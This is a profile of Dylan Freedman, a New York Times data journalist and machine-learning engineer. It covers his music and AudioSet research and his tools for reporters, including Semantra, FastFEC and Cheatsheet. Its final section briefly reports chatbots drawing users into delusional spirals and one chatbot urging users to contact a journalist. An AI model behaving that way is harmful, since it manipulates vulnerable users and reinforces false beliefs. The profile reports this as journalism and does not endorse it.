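# Dylan Freedman: data journalist and machine-learning engineer at The New York Times

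## Who is Dylan Freedman, and how did he move from machine-learning research to journalism?

Dylan Freedman is an investigative reporter and machine-learning engineer at The New York Times, where he is A.I. projects editor. In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Freedman works on A.I. Initiatives, the newsroom team that applies such programs to journalism. In his speaker biography for SKUP (2026), a Norwegian conference on investigative reporting, he says he specializes in using AI as "a background element in the reporting process", chiefly to search datasets that would otherwise yield no stories.

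Freedman earned a degree in computer science and music at Harvard in 2015, then spent two years at Google as a software engineer and researcher, according to *Dylan Freedman*, a short biography that Public Radio International published while he was a student. He finished a master's degree in journalism at Stanford in 2018. That year he joined MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps people obtain government records, as lead developer of DocumentCloud, a platform on which reporters analyse and share documents. *Year in FOIA 2018* (2018) lists him among MuckRock's new staff. He later became principal software engineer at The Washington Post, then left for the Times in 2024. MediaPost reported his 2025 promotion to his present post in *NYT Appoints Mukul Devichand, Dylan Freedman To Its AI Initiatives Team*.

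### Chords by computer and by ear

Freedman's first published research was his bachelor's thesis, *Correlational Harmonic Metrics* (2015), which studied software that transcribes chords from music recordings. The best programs at the time got about 80% of the chords right in popular Western music, and researchers normally measured only this accuracy. Freedman wanted to know whether the errors matter when someone searches a music collection by its chords, and whether the computer's chords lead to the same songs as chords transcribed by a trained musician.

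He turned the thesis into a conference paper with the Harvard computer scientist Eddie Kohler and the composer Hans Tutschku. In *Correlating Extracted and Ground-Truth Harmonic Data in Music Retrieval Tasks*, Freedman, Kohler and Tutschku (2015) started with a McGill University collection in which musicians had annotated the chords of more than 1,000 songs from the American Billboard charts. They found recordings of 529 of these songs and ran a free program, Chordino, on each to get a second set of chords for the same music. They picked Chordino partly because it was older than the McGill annotations, so nobody could have tuned it to them.

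They compared songs using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, a method from molecular biology that finds the best-matching stretches of two sequences while allowing for substitutions and gaps. Since the same progression can appear in any key, they tried all twelve transpositions and kept the highest score. The algorithm also requires a similarity score for each pair of chords. One measure they tried divides the number of notes two chords share by the number of distinct notes in the two combined. C major (C, E, G) and A minor (A, C, E) share two notes out of four, which gives 0.5. Another measure, based on how listeners perceive chords within a key, worked better.

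The first test ranked every possible pair of songs by similarity, once with the musicians' chords and once with Chordino's. The second ranked all the songs against 100 random chord sequences, as a crude stand-in for a search engine. Both tests used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The best results were 0.76 for the pairs and 0.78 for the searches.

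Those are best-case figures, because an automatic procedure tried 1,000 rounds of settings for each test to raise the correlation, and the paper gives the winning score on the same songs. Average agreement in the search test was much lower, between 0.35 and 0.53 depending on how the program scored similarity. Smith-Waterman scores also tend to rise with the length of a sequence, and the winning settings for the pairs made no correction for length, so part of the 0.76 may come from long songs scoring high in both lists. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged a more basic problem, which is that two rankings can agree without either being right, and no reliable set of human judgements about similar progressions existed to check them against. Their conclusion that practical search systems could do without human annotation went slightly beyond the evidence, but they had good grounds for thinking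 that a rough machine transcript can preserve much of the ranking that a careful human one would give.

### AudioSet

At Google, Freedman worked on sound in general, including barks, sirens and boiling water. Image recognition had advanced quickly with the help of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, but researchers on sound had nothing of that size. Google introduced AudioSet in 2017 to fill this gap. *Audio Set*, the paper by Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues that introduced it, describes how they built the collection. Freedman is the third of its eight authors.

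To build a vocabulary, the group first searched web text for phrases of the form "sounds, such as X and Y". This yielded over 3,000 terms, which they sorted by hand into a hierarchy of 632 classes. An ordinary listener had to be able to tell the classes apart by ear alone, so the list includes "thump" but not a bare foot stamping on a wooden floor. The hierarchy also allows broader answers, so a program that cannot distinguish between "growl", "bark" and "howl" can label the sound as a dog sound.

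Human raters then listened to ten-second clips of YouTube videos, with the picture but without the title, and marked each proposed sound as "present", "not present" or "unsure". The majority decided, with a third person rating a clip only if the first two disagreed on any label. The raters were unanimous in 76.2% of votes. Agreement was high for accordions and very low for boiling and bicycles. The dataset in the paper contained 1,789,621 clips, nearly 5,000 hours in total, and 56% of the clips contained music.

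Majority votes do not catch a mistake that all the raters share. Ellis (2017) described some of these mistakes in *Announcing AudioSet*. Raters had been applying the class "Dribble", which meant an uneven flow of water, to basketballs. "Roll", meant for a hard object rolling along, had filled up with drum rolls. Google had people rate the troublesome classes again, with instructions, and merged some that nobody could tell apart. The version it released had over two million clips and 527 classes.

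The paper also includes a first attempt at automatic recognition, which achieved a mean average precision of 0.314 over the 485 classes that had enough examples. For each class, such as sirens, a program ranks all the test clips by how likely it rates them to contain that sound. At each clip that does contain a siren, one calculates the share of clips up to that point that contain one. If the only two such clips rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and their average, 0.83, is the average precision for sirens. The 0.314 is the mean of these averages over all the classes, and a perfect system would score 1. Results by class ranged from 0.896 for music to 0.020 for "Rattle". Music scored high partly because it is in more than half of the clips, so even a random ordering would do well.

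That baseline is now nearly ten years old. In *Robust Audio Tagging under Class-wise Supervision Unreliability*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 49.6% on the released version, but it has 527 classes, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the 31.4% of 2017. AudioSet remains a standard test for such systems, and its class labels have spread to other work. The conventional classifiers in *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026) still output AudioSet classes, and the researchers needed a hand-made table to convert these to their own.

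AudioSet's labels have drawn steady criticism. *Unlocking Strong Supervision* (2026) describes AudioSet as the field's primary benchmark but also as limited to a small and possibly biased vocabulary. In *AudioSet-R* (2025), Sun, Xu and colleagues used a chain of AI models to relabel the clips. Programs trained on the new labels did better when tested against the new labels and worse when tested against the old ones. More accurate labels would produce this result, but so would labels that were merely more consistent, so the scores alone don't show which set is better.

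### A million videos, and what an embedding is

Labelling sounds by hand is slow, so Jansen, Gemmeke and colleagues looked for a way to do less of it. In a companion study, *Large-Scale Audio Event Discovery in One Million YouTube Videos*, they had a program sort 45,000 hours of sound into groups without telling it what any of the sounds were. Freedman is the last of the six authors. The method depends on embeddings, which are also important to the tools he later made for reporters.

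An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of sound, text or image, so that similar items get similar numbers. In this study, a neural network, a kind of machine-learning program, turned every 0.96 seconds of audio into 128 numbers. In a simplified example with two numbers per sound, one dog's bark might become (4, 3), another dog's bark (3, 4) and a car engine (−3, 4). If each is drawn as an arrow from the same point, the two barks point in nearly the same direction and the engine points elsewhere. Cosine distance is the usual measure of this difference in direction. To calculate it, you multiply the two lists position by position, add up the results, divide by each arrow's length (both are 5 here), and subtract the result from 1. The distance is 1 − (12 + 12)/25 = 0.04 between the two barks, and 1 − (−12 + 12)/25 = 1 between the first bark and the engine.

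The program took the sounds one at a time. It added each sound to the nearest group within a set distance, or started a new group if there was none. With the limit at 0.25, the loosest the researchers tried, the second bark would join the first and the engine would start a new group. Nobody had to choose the number of groups in advance. With some shortcuts for finding the nearest group, 40 processor cores sorted the whole collection in under ten hours.

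To test whether the groups were meaningful, Jansen and colleagues used human labels for 200 of AudioSet's classes. They compared the embeddings with a simpler description of the audio, the strength of each frequency band over time. When both methods spread a typical sound over ten groups, 92.6% of an embedding group came from clips with the right label, compared with 78.3% for the simpler description. Google had trained the network on a different task that included only 86 of the 200 classes, so the embeddings also worked for sounds outside the network's training labels.

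At the loosest setting, 50 clips of a typical sound fell into about six groups. A person could label one example from each group instead of all 50 clips, which cuts the work by 88% but can leave up to one label in ten wrong. These figures are medians, and results varied by sound. Accordions and knocking engines formed almost perfect groups, while "farm animals" and "video game music", which are ideas more than sounds, did not.

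The same arithmetic works on writing. Semantic search uses embeddings to find passages close in meaning to a query even when they share no words with it, so a search for "layoffs" can turn up a memo about letting 200 people go. Freedman later built a semantic search program, Semantra, for journalists. If the memo is a scanned page, text recognition software (often called OCR) first has to turn the picture of text into text that a computer can search. A large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Semantic search returns passages that somebody wrote, but a language model produces new ones, so a reporter has to check the model's output differently.

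### From Google to Stanford

The student biography is the closest thing to a contemporary statement of why Freedman left engineering for journalism. According to PRI, his interest came from "a deep appreciation for writing and desire to engage with society". He planned to study how algorithms could make news less biased, make investigative stories cheaper to produce, and support new ways of taking in information. The biography is limited evidence because it is only a few lines on a contributor's page and mentions no particular event that made him change course. But the plan was specific, and its aim of making investigations cheaper describes much of his later work.

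At Stanford he also did ordinary reporting, contributing in December 2017 to a story on the wildfires in Sonoma County, California. PRI's programme The World produced it with students on the course, and the Boston broadcaster GBH carried it as *After the California wildfires, community leaders are trying to rebuild homes* (2017). The story followed immigrant families who had lost homes or work and were afraid to ask for federal aid, because the application form allowed the government to share their details with other agencies. County officials had struggled to send out warnings in Spanish, and a bilingual radio station had filled part of the gap. Freedman took some of the photographs. After publication, the editors removed a picture of a community worker's family, who had agreed to appear in it but later became concerned for their safety.

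None of this called for machine learning, and Freedman credits the course with teaching him the craft of reporting. In an interview for the Stanford Journalism Program's *How Stanford Journalism alums are innovating*, he singled out the core classes in news writing, multimedia reporting and data journalism. He had arrived with the technical skills, and the classes gave him "such a deep ethos for how to responsibly hold people to account". He also learned who does what in a newsroom, which he uses daily at the Times. By 2020, two years after graduating, he had also taught data journalism at Temple University. His biography for that year's Online News Association conference, ONA20, still described him as a "long-time programmer and recent journalist".

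## What software did he build for reporters before joining the Times?

### DocumentCloud

Freedman took over development of DocumentCloud after it merged with MuckRock in June 2018. Reporters upload documents to the platform, search and annotate them in private, and later publish them or embed a page in an article. DocumentCloud grew out of a 2009 contest run by the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism. Ted Han was its lead technologist from 2011 to 2018, according to OpenNews. By 2019 more than a thousand news organizations had uploaded millions of documents, some of them for the Panama Papers, the 2016 investigation of offshore companies.

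The following April, the US Justice Department released special counsel Robert Mueller's report on the 2016 presidential election. The DocumentCloud team had expected a rush and increased its server capacity five-fold. This was barely enough, according to Technical.ly's *In the wake of the Mueller Report*. Freedman told the outlet that the team was "still completely slammed" when more than 100 journalists tried to upload the 448-page report at once. DocumentCloud turns each page of an upload into an image, so a hundred copies meant about 45,000 pages to process, nearly all of them duplicates.

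MuckRock was by then rebuilding the platform, with help from a $250,000 grant for the technical side of the merger, and first previewed it in September 2019. A year later, the programme for ONA's *Knight Presents*, a conference session on the new version, described it as "purpose-built for breaking news situations".

One of the larger changes was to the document viewer. MuckRock's *Release Notes* explain that PDF files are slow to display. A browser may have to download hundreds of megabytes before it can show some pages. A file of more than 1,000 pages can crash it, and government agencies sometimes answer a records request with tens of thousands. DocumentCloud had always avoided the problem by showing images of only the pages near the reader's position. This worked even on very old computers, and published documents had collected nearly two billion views. But zooming was clumsy, and users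 increasingly shared links to the raw PDFs, which lacked the search features and the reporters' notes.

The new viewer kept the images but placed them differently. When someone opens a document, the browser first loads the dimensions of every page and calculates each page's position in a single long column. If every page is 1,000 units high, for example, page 300 starts at 299,000. When the reader scrolls to that point in a window 800 units high, the browser needs only the image of page 300. Zooming changes the formula that converts positions in the document to positions on the screen. When the reader pinches to zoom, the program reverses the formula to find which point of the page is under the fingers. MuckRock's developers reported that even a 20,000-page document would open instantly.

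The team also extended text recognition from 22 languages to 103, and Freedman announced support for over 70 file types in a post for MuckRock. Moving the existing users took longer because the team had to transfer roughly 3,000 newsrooms and 100 million pages. It started with about half a dozen newsrooms that had one user each and no documents, so a mistake would do little harm. By February 2021 it had moved the last users and was preparing to shut down the old servers.

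MuckRock replaced this version's user interface in late 2024. Allan Lasser, a MuckRock developer, explained in *Rebuilding DocumentCloud's Frontend* (2025) that the custom framework behind it had been the best solution in 2018–19, but by 2023 the team was spending as much time working around its quirks as adding features. Readers also had to wait, often for many seconds, while the whole application downloaded. The back end, which stores and processes the documents, was a separate service, so the developers could leave it in place. DocumentCloud now has millions of visitors a month.

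### Election software at The Washington Post

Freedman's next employer was The Washington Post. There he wrote election software and open-source tools, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. His profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, features two of the Post's tools, FastFEC and Crosswalker. Both projects belong to the newspaper, so colleagues may have written parts of them.

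FastFEC, which dates from September 2021, converts campaign-finance reports into tables. Political committees file these reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them quickly but in an awkward format. A single file mixes many types of record that need different columns, such as donations and payments to printers. FastFEC sorts the records by type and writes each type to its own CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open.

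Large filings had already caused trouble for FEC Itemizer, a public database run by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. It originally parsed each filing when a reader asked for it. In *Upgrading FEC Itemizer for the 2016 Campaign*, ProPublica described moving its data into a database so that filings with hundreds or thousands of records would load faster. FastFEC makes the parsing itself faster. Freedman and his colleagues wrote it in C, which gives programmers close control of memory. It writes out records as it reads a filing instead of loading the whole file first, and it can start on a filing that is still downloading.

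Ecosyste.ms' *FastFEC* (2021), a listing that reproduces the project's own page, includes one benchmark. On a MacBook Air, the program converted an 8.4-gigabyte filing in 1 minute 42 seconds and used 1.7 megabytes of memory, about a five-thousandth of the file's size. The benchmark covers one filing on one machine and doesn't compare the program with others, but it shows that a reporter doesn't need a server to open the largest filings. The Post was still updating the code in April 2025, after Freedman had left. Immunant, a software company, has used an automatic translator to produce a version in the language Rust.

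Crosswalker deals with names that differ between two tables. A crosswalk is a list that links each entry in one dataset to the matching entry in another, and the Post describes the program as "a general purpose tool for text-based crosswalking". Suppose a reporter wants to add party membership from a state's list of candidates to a county's election results, and the two offices have typed the names differently:

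| County results | State candidate list |
|---|---|
| Jon Smyth | John Smith |
| Lee, Dana | Dana Lee |
| Wm. O'Neill | William ONeill |

An ordinary spreadsheet lookup would match none of these rows, because it requires identical text. Fuzzy matching looks for the most similar entry instead. One common measure counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. "Jon Smyth" becomes "John Smith" in two steps, by adding an "h" and replacing the "y" with an "i". It also becomes "Joan Smith" in two steps, so if the state's list includes both names, they are equally close and a person has to check. "Lee, Dana" needs many changes to become "Dana Lee", even though the match is obvious, so some programs compare whole words regardless of their order.

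Fuzzy matching has many uses outside elections. Harlow (2022), a Financial Times developer who taught a class on it for data journalists, described it as an increasingly important way to find connections between public figures and companies. A false match could link an innocent person to someone else's business.

### Textra

Freedman also wrote programs under his own name. In December 2022, he started Textra, a Mac program that extracts text from images, PDFs and audio recordings. Users run it from the command line by typing a command such as `textra interview.mp3`, which prints a transcript of the recording.

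Textra is very small because it uses recognition software built into macOS. It passes files to Apple's tools for reading text in pictures and transcribing speech, then collects the results. It needs macOS 13 or later. The developer Simon Willison recommended it in *textra* (2023), noting that it took up only 432 kilobytes, produced high-quality text and could read handwriting.

Freedman's demonstration uses the Mueller report again. The screenshot in Ecosyste.ms' *textra* (2022) shows the program reading 1.34 pages a second. At that speed, all 448 pages would take about five and a half minutes. The program can write the text to one file or to a separate file for each page, and an experimental option also records where on the page the text appears. Freedman last changed the code in April 2023. By March 2025 the project had 736 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like.

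### Semantra

In March 2023, Freedman published Semantra, a free semantic search program that helps reporters find information in text documents and runs on their own computers. He said it was for people "seeking needles in haystacks", such as journalists going through leaked documents on deadline.

The reporter starts the program by typing its name and a list of text or PDF files. Semantra splits each file into passages of 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each passage repeats the last 16 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence on the boundary is less likely to lose its context. A machine-learning model then computes an embedding for every passage. The first run is slow, partly because the computer has to download the model, which is several hundred megabytes. Semantra saves the embeddings, so later searches of the same files start almost at once.

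It then opens a search page in the web browser. When the reporter types a query, Semantra computes its embedding with the same model and ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings match it. The page lists up to ten passages per document, each with a score. According to *Semantra*, the project's page on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python programs, a score of around 0.50 already indicates a strong match. To show why a passage ranked highly, Semantra highlights the two stretches of it, each about 21 tokens long, that are most relevant to the query. Clicking a result opens the document at that passage.

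Jeremy Merrill, a data reporter at The Washington Post, made a similar program for spreadsheets called Meaningfully. GIJN's *Journalism-First Tools to Search Spreadsheet Text* (2026) describes how Merrill, at a conference, loaded text from a securities filing and typed "he got fired". One result stated that a person would receive no severance and would forfeit any equity not vested by "his termination date". Keyword search would have missed that sentence because it has no words in common with the query.

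To simplify, suppose each text becomes two numbers, as in the example with the dogs' barks. The query "he got fired" becomes (1, 0), the severance sentence (0.6, 0.8), and a sentence about a potter who fired some bowls (0.28, 0.96). Each arrow has a length of 1, so multiplying and adding as before gives the similarity directly, which is 0.6 for the severance sentence and 0.28 for the potter sentence. Semantic search ranks the severance sentence first, while a keyword search for "fired" finds only the potter sentence.

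The reporter can also use plus and minus buttons to mark a result as more or less like what they want, and the next search takes this into account. Queries can include plus and minus signs too. Someone looking for staff departures might search for "leaves" and subtract "trees".

### What semantic search gets wrong

Semantra lists the passages nearest to a query even when they are irrelevant, so the reporter has to judge whether the top result answers the question. A keyword search, by contrast, finds nothing when a word isn't in the documents, which is useful to know. Freedman kept the weak results on purpose because small differences in score can matter when a user adds and subtracts queries.

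Semantra can also miss a passage that contains the exact words of the query, an error that is harder to notice. This happens because an exact match is only one of many things that affect an embedding, and it makes Semantra a poor choice for looking up a surname or a case number. By default, the program uses a shortcut that finds the nearest passages faster but slightly less accurately, though a user can have it check every passage instead. Semantra also scores each short passage separately, so it has difficulty with facts that appear far apart in a document.

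Newer systems often pair semantic search with keyword search. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free database of US court decisions, added semantic search in November 2025, and Gao (2025), in *Semantic Search API Now Live!*, presented it as a complement to the existing keyword search. Investigative Reporters and Editors, an American association of journalists, combined the two in its archive's search engine in February 2026. A careful reporter using Semantra has to run the keyword search separately.

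Freedman explained on the project page that chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes produce plausible but false information, which the user must then verify. Semantra instead "treats primary source material as the only source of truth" and does not write answers or summaries.

### Leaked documents and local processing

Running the search locally matters most when the documents are secret. If a reporter uploads a leaked file to an online service, the company running it has a copy that hackers might steal or a court might order it to hand over. With Semantra's default model, the text stays on the reporter's machine. Freedman also included a faster option that uses OpenAI's embedding model, but warned that it costs money and shares data with an outside company.

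Version 0.1.3 of Semantra was less private by default than its design suggests. It made its search page available on all of the computer's network connections, so someone else on the same Wi-Fi could have reached it if no firewall blocked them. Later instructions, in Ecosyste.ms' *Semantra* (2023), list a safer default that accepts connections only from the user's own computer. Users of the older version can choose that setting manually.

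Semantra became the most popular of these programs on GitHub. It had 2,612 stars in May 2025 and 2,710 by July 2026, compared with 76 for FastFEC in April 2025. Most of the interest came in its first two years, and development has also slowed. When Ecosyste.ms checked in May 2025, the last change to the code dated from August 2024, the year Freedman joined the Times. Stars measure interest more than use, and it's unclear how many came from reporters. But journalists still recommend the program. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, mentioned it in 2026 as a free alternative to Meaningfully and described such tools as a middle ground between keyword search and chatbots.

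## What does he do at The New York Times?

Freedman joined the Times in 2024 as a senior machine-learning engineer on A.I. Initiatives, then a new team. Zach Seward, a co-founder of the business news site Quartz, leads it. The paper's editors had asked Seward to help set rules for generative AI and build a small group to experiment with it, according to MediaPost's *Zach Seward To Serve as Editorial Director of AI Initiatives At 'NYT'*. By September 2025 the team had eight members, four of them engineers. They usually help one reporter with one project, often on a tight deadline, and then turn the method into something others can reuse. Seward said in Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy* that research and investigations are "by far the biggest use of our resources".

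The Times appointed Freedman A.I. projects editor in 2025. He leads the team's efforts to help reporters with research and investigations, and works from the Washington bureau, MediaPost reported. Mukul Devichand, appointed at the same time, took on projects for readers, including one on search.

Duy Nguyen, another colleague, described the team's main tools in *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* and credited Freedman with developing Cheatsheet, the one for investigative reporters. Nguyen's own tool, Echo, applies one instruction to any number of Times articles, for instance to draft a summary of each. Nguyen also worked on Stet, a method for judging the quality of such summaries, with Rubina Fillion, whom the Online News Association lists as the team's deputy editorial director.

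### Cheatsheet

Cheatsheet grew out of a single investigation. In 2024, a Times reporter came to the team with about 500 hours of leaked Zoom recordings from the Election Integrity Network, which accounts of the project call only an "election interference group". The reporter needed results before the presidential election. Software transcribed the recordings into about five million words, but someone reading 250 words a minute would have needed 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read them all.

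Keyword searches helped little because people in the meetings did not describe what they were doing in words a reporter could guess. The team searched for topics using semantic search, the technique behind Semantra. It also relied on two reporters who had covered threats to American elections for a combined 18 years and knew what would be news. Jordaan (2025) describes in *Divining data* how such expertise goes into the AI's instructions. The work led to a major story before the election.

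The tool that followed looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter uploads a collection of material, such as police records or videos of council meetings, then picks a "recipe", a workflow that the team has tested for one task. Recipes include translating, searching the web, pulling out quotations and sorting items into categories. Each recipe reads one column and writes its results into a new one, which another recipe can then use. In one of Nguyen's examples, a reporter extracts the text from social media posts about protests in Turkey and then translates it.

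Cheatsheet sends many requests to the AI model at once. If each took 30 seconds, 200 requests would take 100 minutes one at a time, but two minutes in batches of 50. A reporter can therefore try an instruction, see where it goes wrong and run a better version.

Suppose a reporter has videos of 200 speeches by a governor and wants every promise to keep a hospital open. One recipe transcribes the videos. Another goes through the transcripts and extracts each passage about the future of a hospital, and a third sorts the passages into promises and other remarks. Cheatsheet labels the columns that AI has filled, as a reminder to check them, and ties the results to the original material. The reporter goes back to the video for each quotation. Four rows of this invented example might look like this:

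| Quotation (AI) | Category (AI) | What the reporter finds in the video |
|---|---|---|
| "We will keep Mercy Hospital open" | Promise | Correct |
| "No hospital will close on my watch" | Promise | The governor was quoting a predecessor |
| "We can close the Eastside hospital" | Other | The governor said "can't" |
| "I guarantee funding for every hospital" | Promise | The AI condensed a long answer into words that the governor never used |

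Only the first row can go straight onto the vetted list. In the Eastside row, one misheard word in the transcript also spoils the quotation and the category, which is a drawback of chaining recipes. If three recipes were each right 95% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be right for only about 86% of the rows (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

A chatbot could attempt the same task, but it would answer with a single piece of text, and the reporter would have trouble seeing which speeches it had skipped. In a spreadsheet, a skipped speech leaves a visible gap in its row. The programme of NLGJA (2026), an American association of LGBTQ+ journalists, contrasts Cheatsheet's emphasis on primary sources with a "black box" chat interface. Aaron Brezel, a developer outside the Times, argued for spreadsheets for similar reasons at a conference in Baltimore in May 2026, according to Consumer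 Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026). Seward has also noticed that people who can ask a chatbot for anything often don't know what to ask. A menu of recipes gives them somewhere to start.

In September 2025 several dozen reporters were using Cheatsheet. By the following February, about 300 people had tried it and 50 were "really active users", according to a Nieman Lab report quoted by the blog Roblog. The newsroom has about 2,000 people, so roughly one in seven had tried it and one in forty used it heavily. The team's entry for a journalism prize, the Online News Association's *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, puts the number of journalists who benefit in the hundreds, which is closer to the number who had tried Cheatsheet than to the number of active users. The newsroom was starting at least one new Cheatsheet project a day. Reporters had used it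 to translate Syrian prison records and to find out how China misused American money meant for panda conservation.

Some of its recipes also support the Manosphere Report, an email that summarizes new episodes of dozens of podcasts, many of them popular with young conservative men. Seward said the email gave the newsroom an early signal that part of President Trump's base was unhappy with the administration, according to the Nieman Lab report, which Willison (2026) also quotes.

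### Speeches, debates and the Epstein files

For a story on Donald Trump's age and mental fitness, reporters used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of his speeches for themes such as rambling, fixation and profanity. They then narrowed the results to a carefully checked set of examples, which they used to describe how his rhetoric had changed over a decade.

The checked examples show that Trump said those things. Any claim that he says them more often than he used to relies on the scores for all the speeches, which are harder to verify. Anyone can count swear words, but two editors may disagree about what counts as rambling. A change in the mix of speeches could also raise the average score, even if Trump spoke no differently at each kind of event. If improvised rallies always scored 6 for rambling and scripted speeches always scored 2, a year with equal numbers of each would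 average 4, and a year in which three-quarters were rallies would average 5. The reporters may have allowed for this, but the Online News Association entry is too brief to show how. Nguyen describes the project as "analyzing evidence of Donald Trump's cognitive decline", which is a stronger claim than speech scores can support without medical evidence.

After the shooting of Charlie Kirk, a right-wing activist, in September 2025, the team analysed dozens of his public debates, going back to 2017, to show how he had refined his tactics to create moments that people would share on social media. Freedman told the Stanford Journalism Program that the analysis took two weeks, while similar ones had once taken months. He was comparing different projects, and the team had gained experience in between, so AI may not account for all of the time saved. An analysis that takes two weeks can be published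 while readers are still following the news.

The largest collection was the Justice Department's release on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which included about 3 million pages, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images and videos. At a page a minute, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read the pages alone.

The Times already had a document platform, DocTools, and added semantic search for the images and videos. This search can find a photograph of people on a boat even if it has no caption, because the software computes comparable embeddings for words and pictures. The team also built the "Epstein Files Engine", an AI agent that can carry out several steps by itself before it answers. Reporters could ask it any question about the files. Within minutes, it returned leads with citations and compared them with what the Times already knew.

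The engine also used a program that detects duplicates, which are a serious problem in email. If each email in a chain of ten includes all the earlier ones, the files contain 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 messages, only ten of them distinct. A search could return the same claim ten times, and a hurried reader might mistake the copies for separate evidence.

It is hard to establish how much of this was Freedman's own work. Freedman (2026) wrote in the abstract for a talk at SKUP that April that he had "helped produce dozens of stories at The Times", giving the Epstein files as an example of the material. But the prize entry credits the newsroom as a whole, and he described the Kirk analysis as his team's work. He developed the tool that reporters used on Trump's speeches, which is different from reporting or writing the story.

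### Checking for errors

Seward told Digiday's conference that he lives in fear of the Times publishing a mistake that AI helped cause. The team tells reporters to treat a language model like a source they have just met and don't know whether to trust. Reporters have to check every quotation and finding against the original before publication, and the Times will not blame the AI if a mistake gets through.

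Freedman and his colleague James O'Toole devoted a session to such mistakes at the Baltimore conference. Hacks/Hackers' *Smart, Confident, and Wrong* (2026), which describes the session, presents the difficulty as working with systems that "sound confident even when they are wrong". Freedman and O'Toole demonstrated that AI assistants often misrepresent the material they are working from. As a remedy, they proposed a programming maxim, "make invalid states unrepresentable", which means designing a program so that certain errors cannot occur. For example, instead of writing out quotations, the model could be allowed to return only positions in a transcript, such as words 412 to 430, and ordinary code would then copy those words. The model might still pick a misleading passage, but it could not invent a quotation.

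The acceptable amount of error depends on the use. One reporter had a list of 10,000 people who had registered for a tax break in Puerto Rico. Software searched the web for every name, and AI checked the results for signs the reporter was interested in. Seward acknowledged that the output was not entirely accurate, but it identified promising people to call.

A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people are of real interest, and the AI flags 90% of them but also 2% of everyone else. It flags 376 people, 180 correctly and 196 by mistake. More than half the flags are wrong, so 376 would be a poor figure to publish as a count. But if a reporter calls the people flagged, nearly one call in two will be useful, compared with one in fifty if the reporter picked names from the full list at random.

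The calls will expose the 196 mistakes, but not the 20 people whom the AI missed. Likewise, a reporter who checks a quotation against the original video will catch an invented sentence, but has no reason to open a video in which the AI found nothing. One solution is to read a random sample of the passages the AI passed over. If 300 of them contain nothing relevant, the reporter can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the passages it passed over are relevant. Stet similarly sends a random sample of summaries to human editors, in addition to scoring all of them automatically. Nguyen mentions no such sample for Cheatsheet, where the emphasis is on verifying what the AI found.

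Checking the sources also cannot show whether a conclusion follows from them. In its search for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, the Times used AI to compare the writing in hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts. Grammatical habits and unusual technical terms pointed to one suspect, and the journalists checked the analysis against the posts. That check can confirm that the suspect wrote that way. But somebody on the lists would have been the closest match even if Nakamoto had never posted there, so the identification also depends on how much closer the suspect was than everyone else, and on evidence other than style.

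Outsiders can check a published quotation against a recording of a public speech. But Cheatsheet is an internal tool, so they can't run it on speeches they know well to count its mistakes, or see which leads it missed. They also can't tell which companies' models process confidential material. Reporters choose a model with the team's guidance, and Seward said the newsroom used "pretty much all the commercial AI providers as well as open source models".

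Publishing the code would answer some of these questions and let other newsrooms test the recipes on their own documents, although the results would still depend on the model they chose. Nguyen wrote that the Times was interested in releasing Cheatsheet code as open source. The 2026 programme of Dataharvest, a European conference for investigative journalists, advertised a first look at the open-source plans for that May, and NLGJA's programme advertised one for September.

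### His views on AI in reporting

Freedman is less enthusiastic about AI than his job might suggest. In the abstract for his SKUP talk, he wrote that AI can open up stories that would otherwise be impossible to tell, but also that "in many ways it is not useful, or even actively harmful". The stories he meant involve "finding needles in haystacks", the phrase he had used for Semantra three years earlier. The projects at the Times largely support his view, since AI was most clearly useful where there was too much material to read and a person could check each discovery.

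He insists on human guidance, and he told the Stanford Journalism Program that he never writes with AI because, he said, "I really care about my voice." He did not want that voice to be "millions of trapped souls of writers" whose work had been used to train the model. The Times does not use AI to write its articles either, though its journalists may use it to draft headlines and summaries that they then edit.

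At the Baltimore conference, Freedman also distinguished between tools for reporters and tools for readers. A reporter can filter out bad results before anyone else sees them, but readers should not have to, so he argued for tighter limits on what reader-facing tools can produce and for deliberately trying to make them fail before release. The Times soon faced this problem itself. In August 2026, *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reported that the paper was testing a search page with AI-generated summaries that no journalist or editor had reviewed. It was the newsroom's first test of such unreviewed text, and it alarmed some staff.

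Freedman described his position as an "uncomfortable space" because he relies on a technology that has "real potential for harm". By the time he said this, he was also investigating that harm, and had used AI to search a 3,000-page transcript of one man's chatbot conversation that had descended into delusion.

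## How did he come to report on chatbot behaviour, and with whom?

Freedman reported on chatbot delusions with Kashmir Hill, a Times features writer who covers technology. Hill had already written about the subject in *They Asked ChatGPT Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*, published in June 2025. A chatbot had encouraged users to email her, according to The Atlantic's *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025). WBUR (2025), which interviewed her that September, reported that people were contacting journalists and experts after chatbots convinced them that their world wasn't real.

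Conversations with chatbots can run to thousands of pages, and Freedman knew how to search that much material. Reporting on chatbots also fit his team's work, which includes producing stories that explain AI to the public, according to the Stanford Journalism Program. He does not appear to have said publicly how he and Hill began working together.

Their August 2025 article, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, is about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. Brooks gave them his entire conversation with ChatGPT because he wanted AI companies to change their products. NPR (2026) reported that he had used the chatbot for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie.

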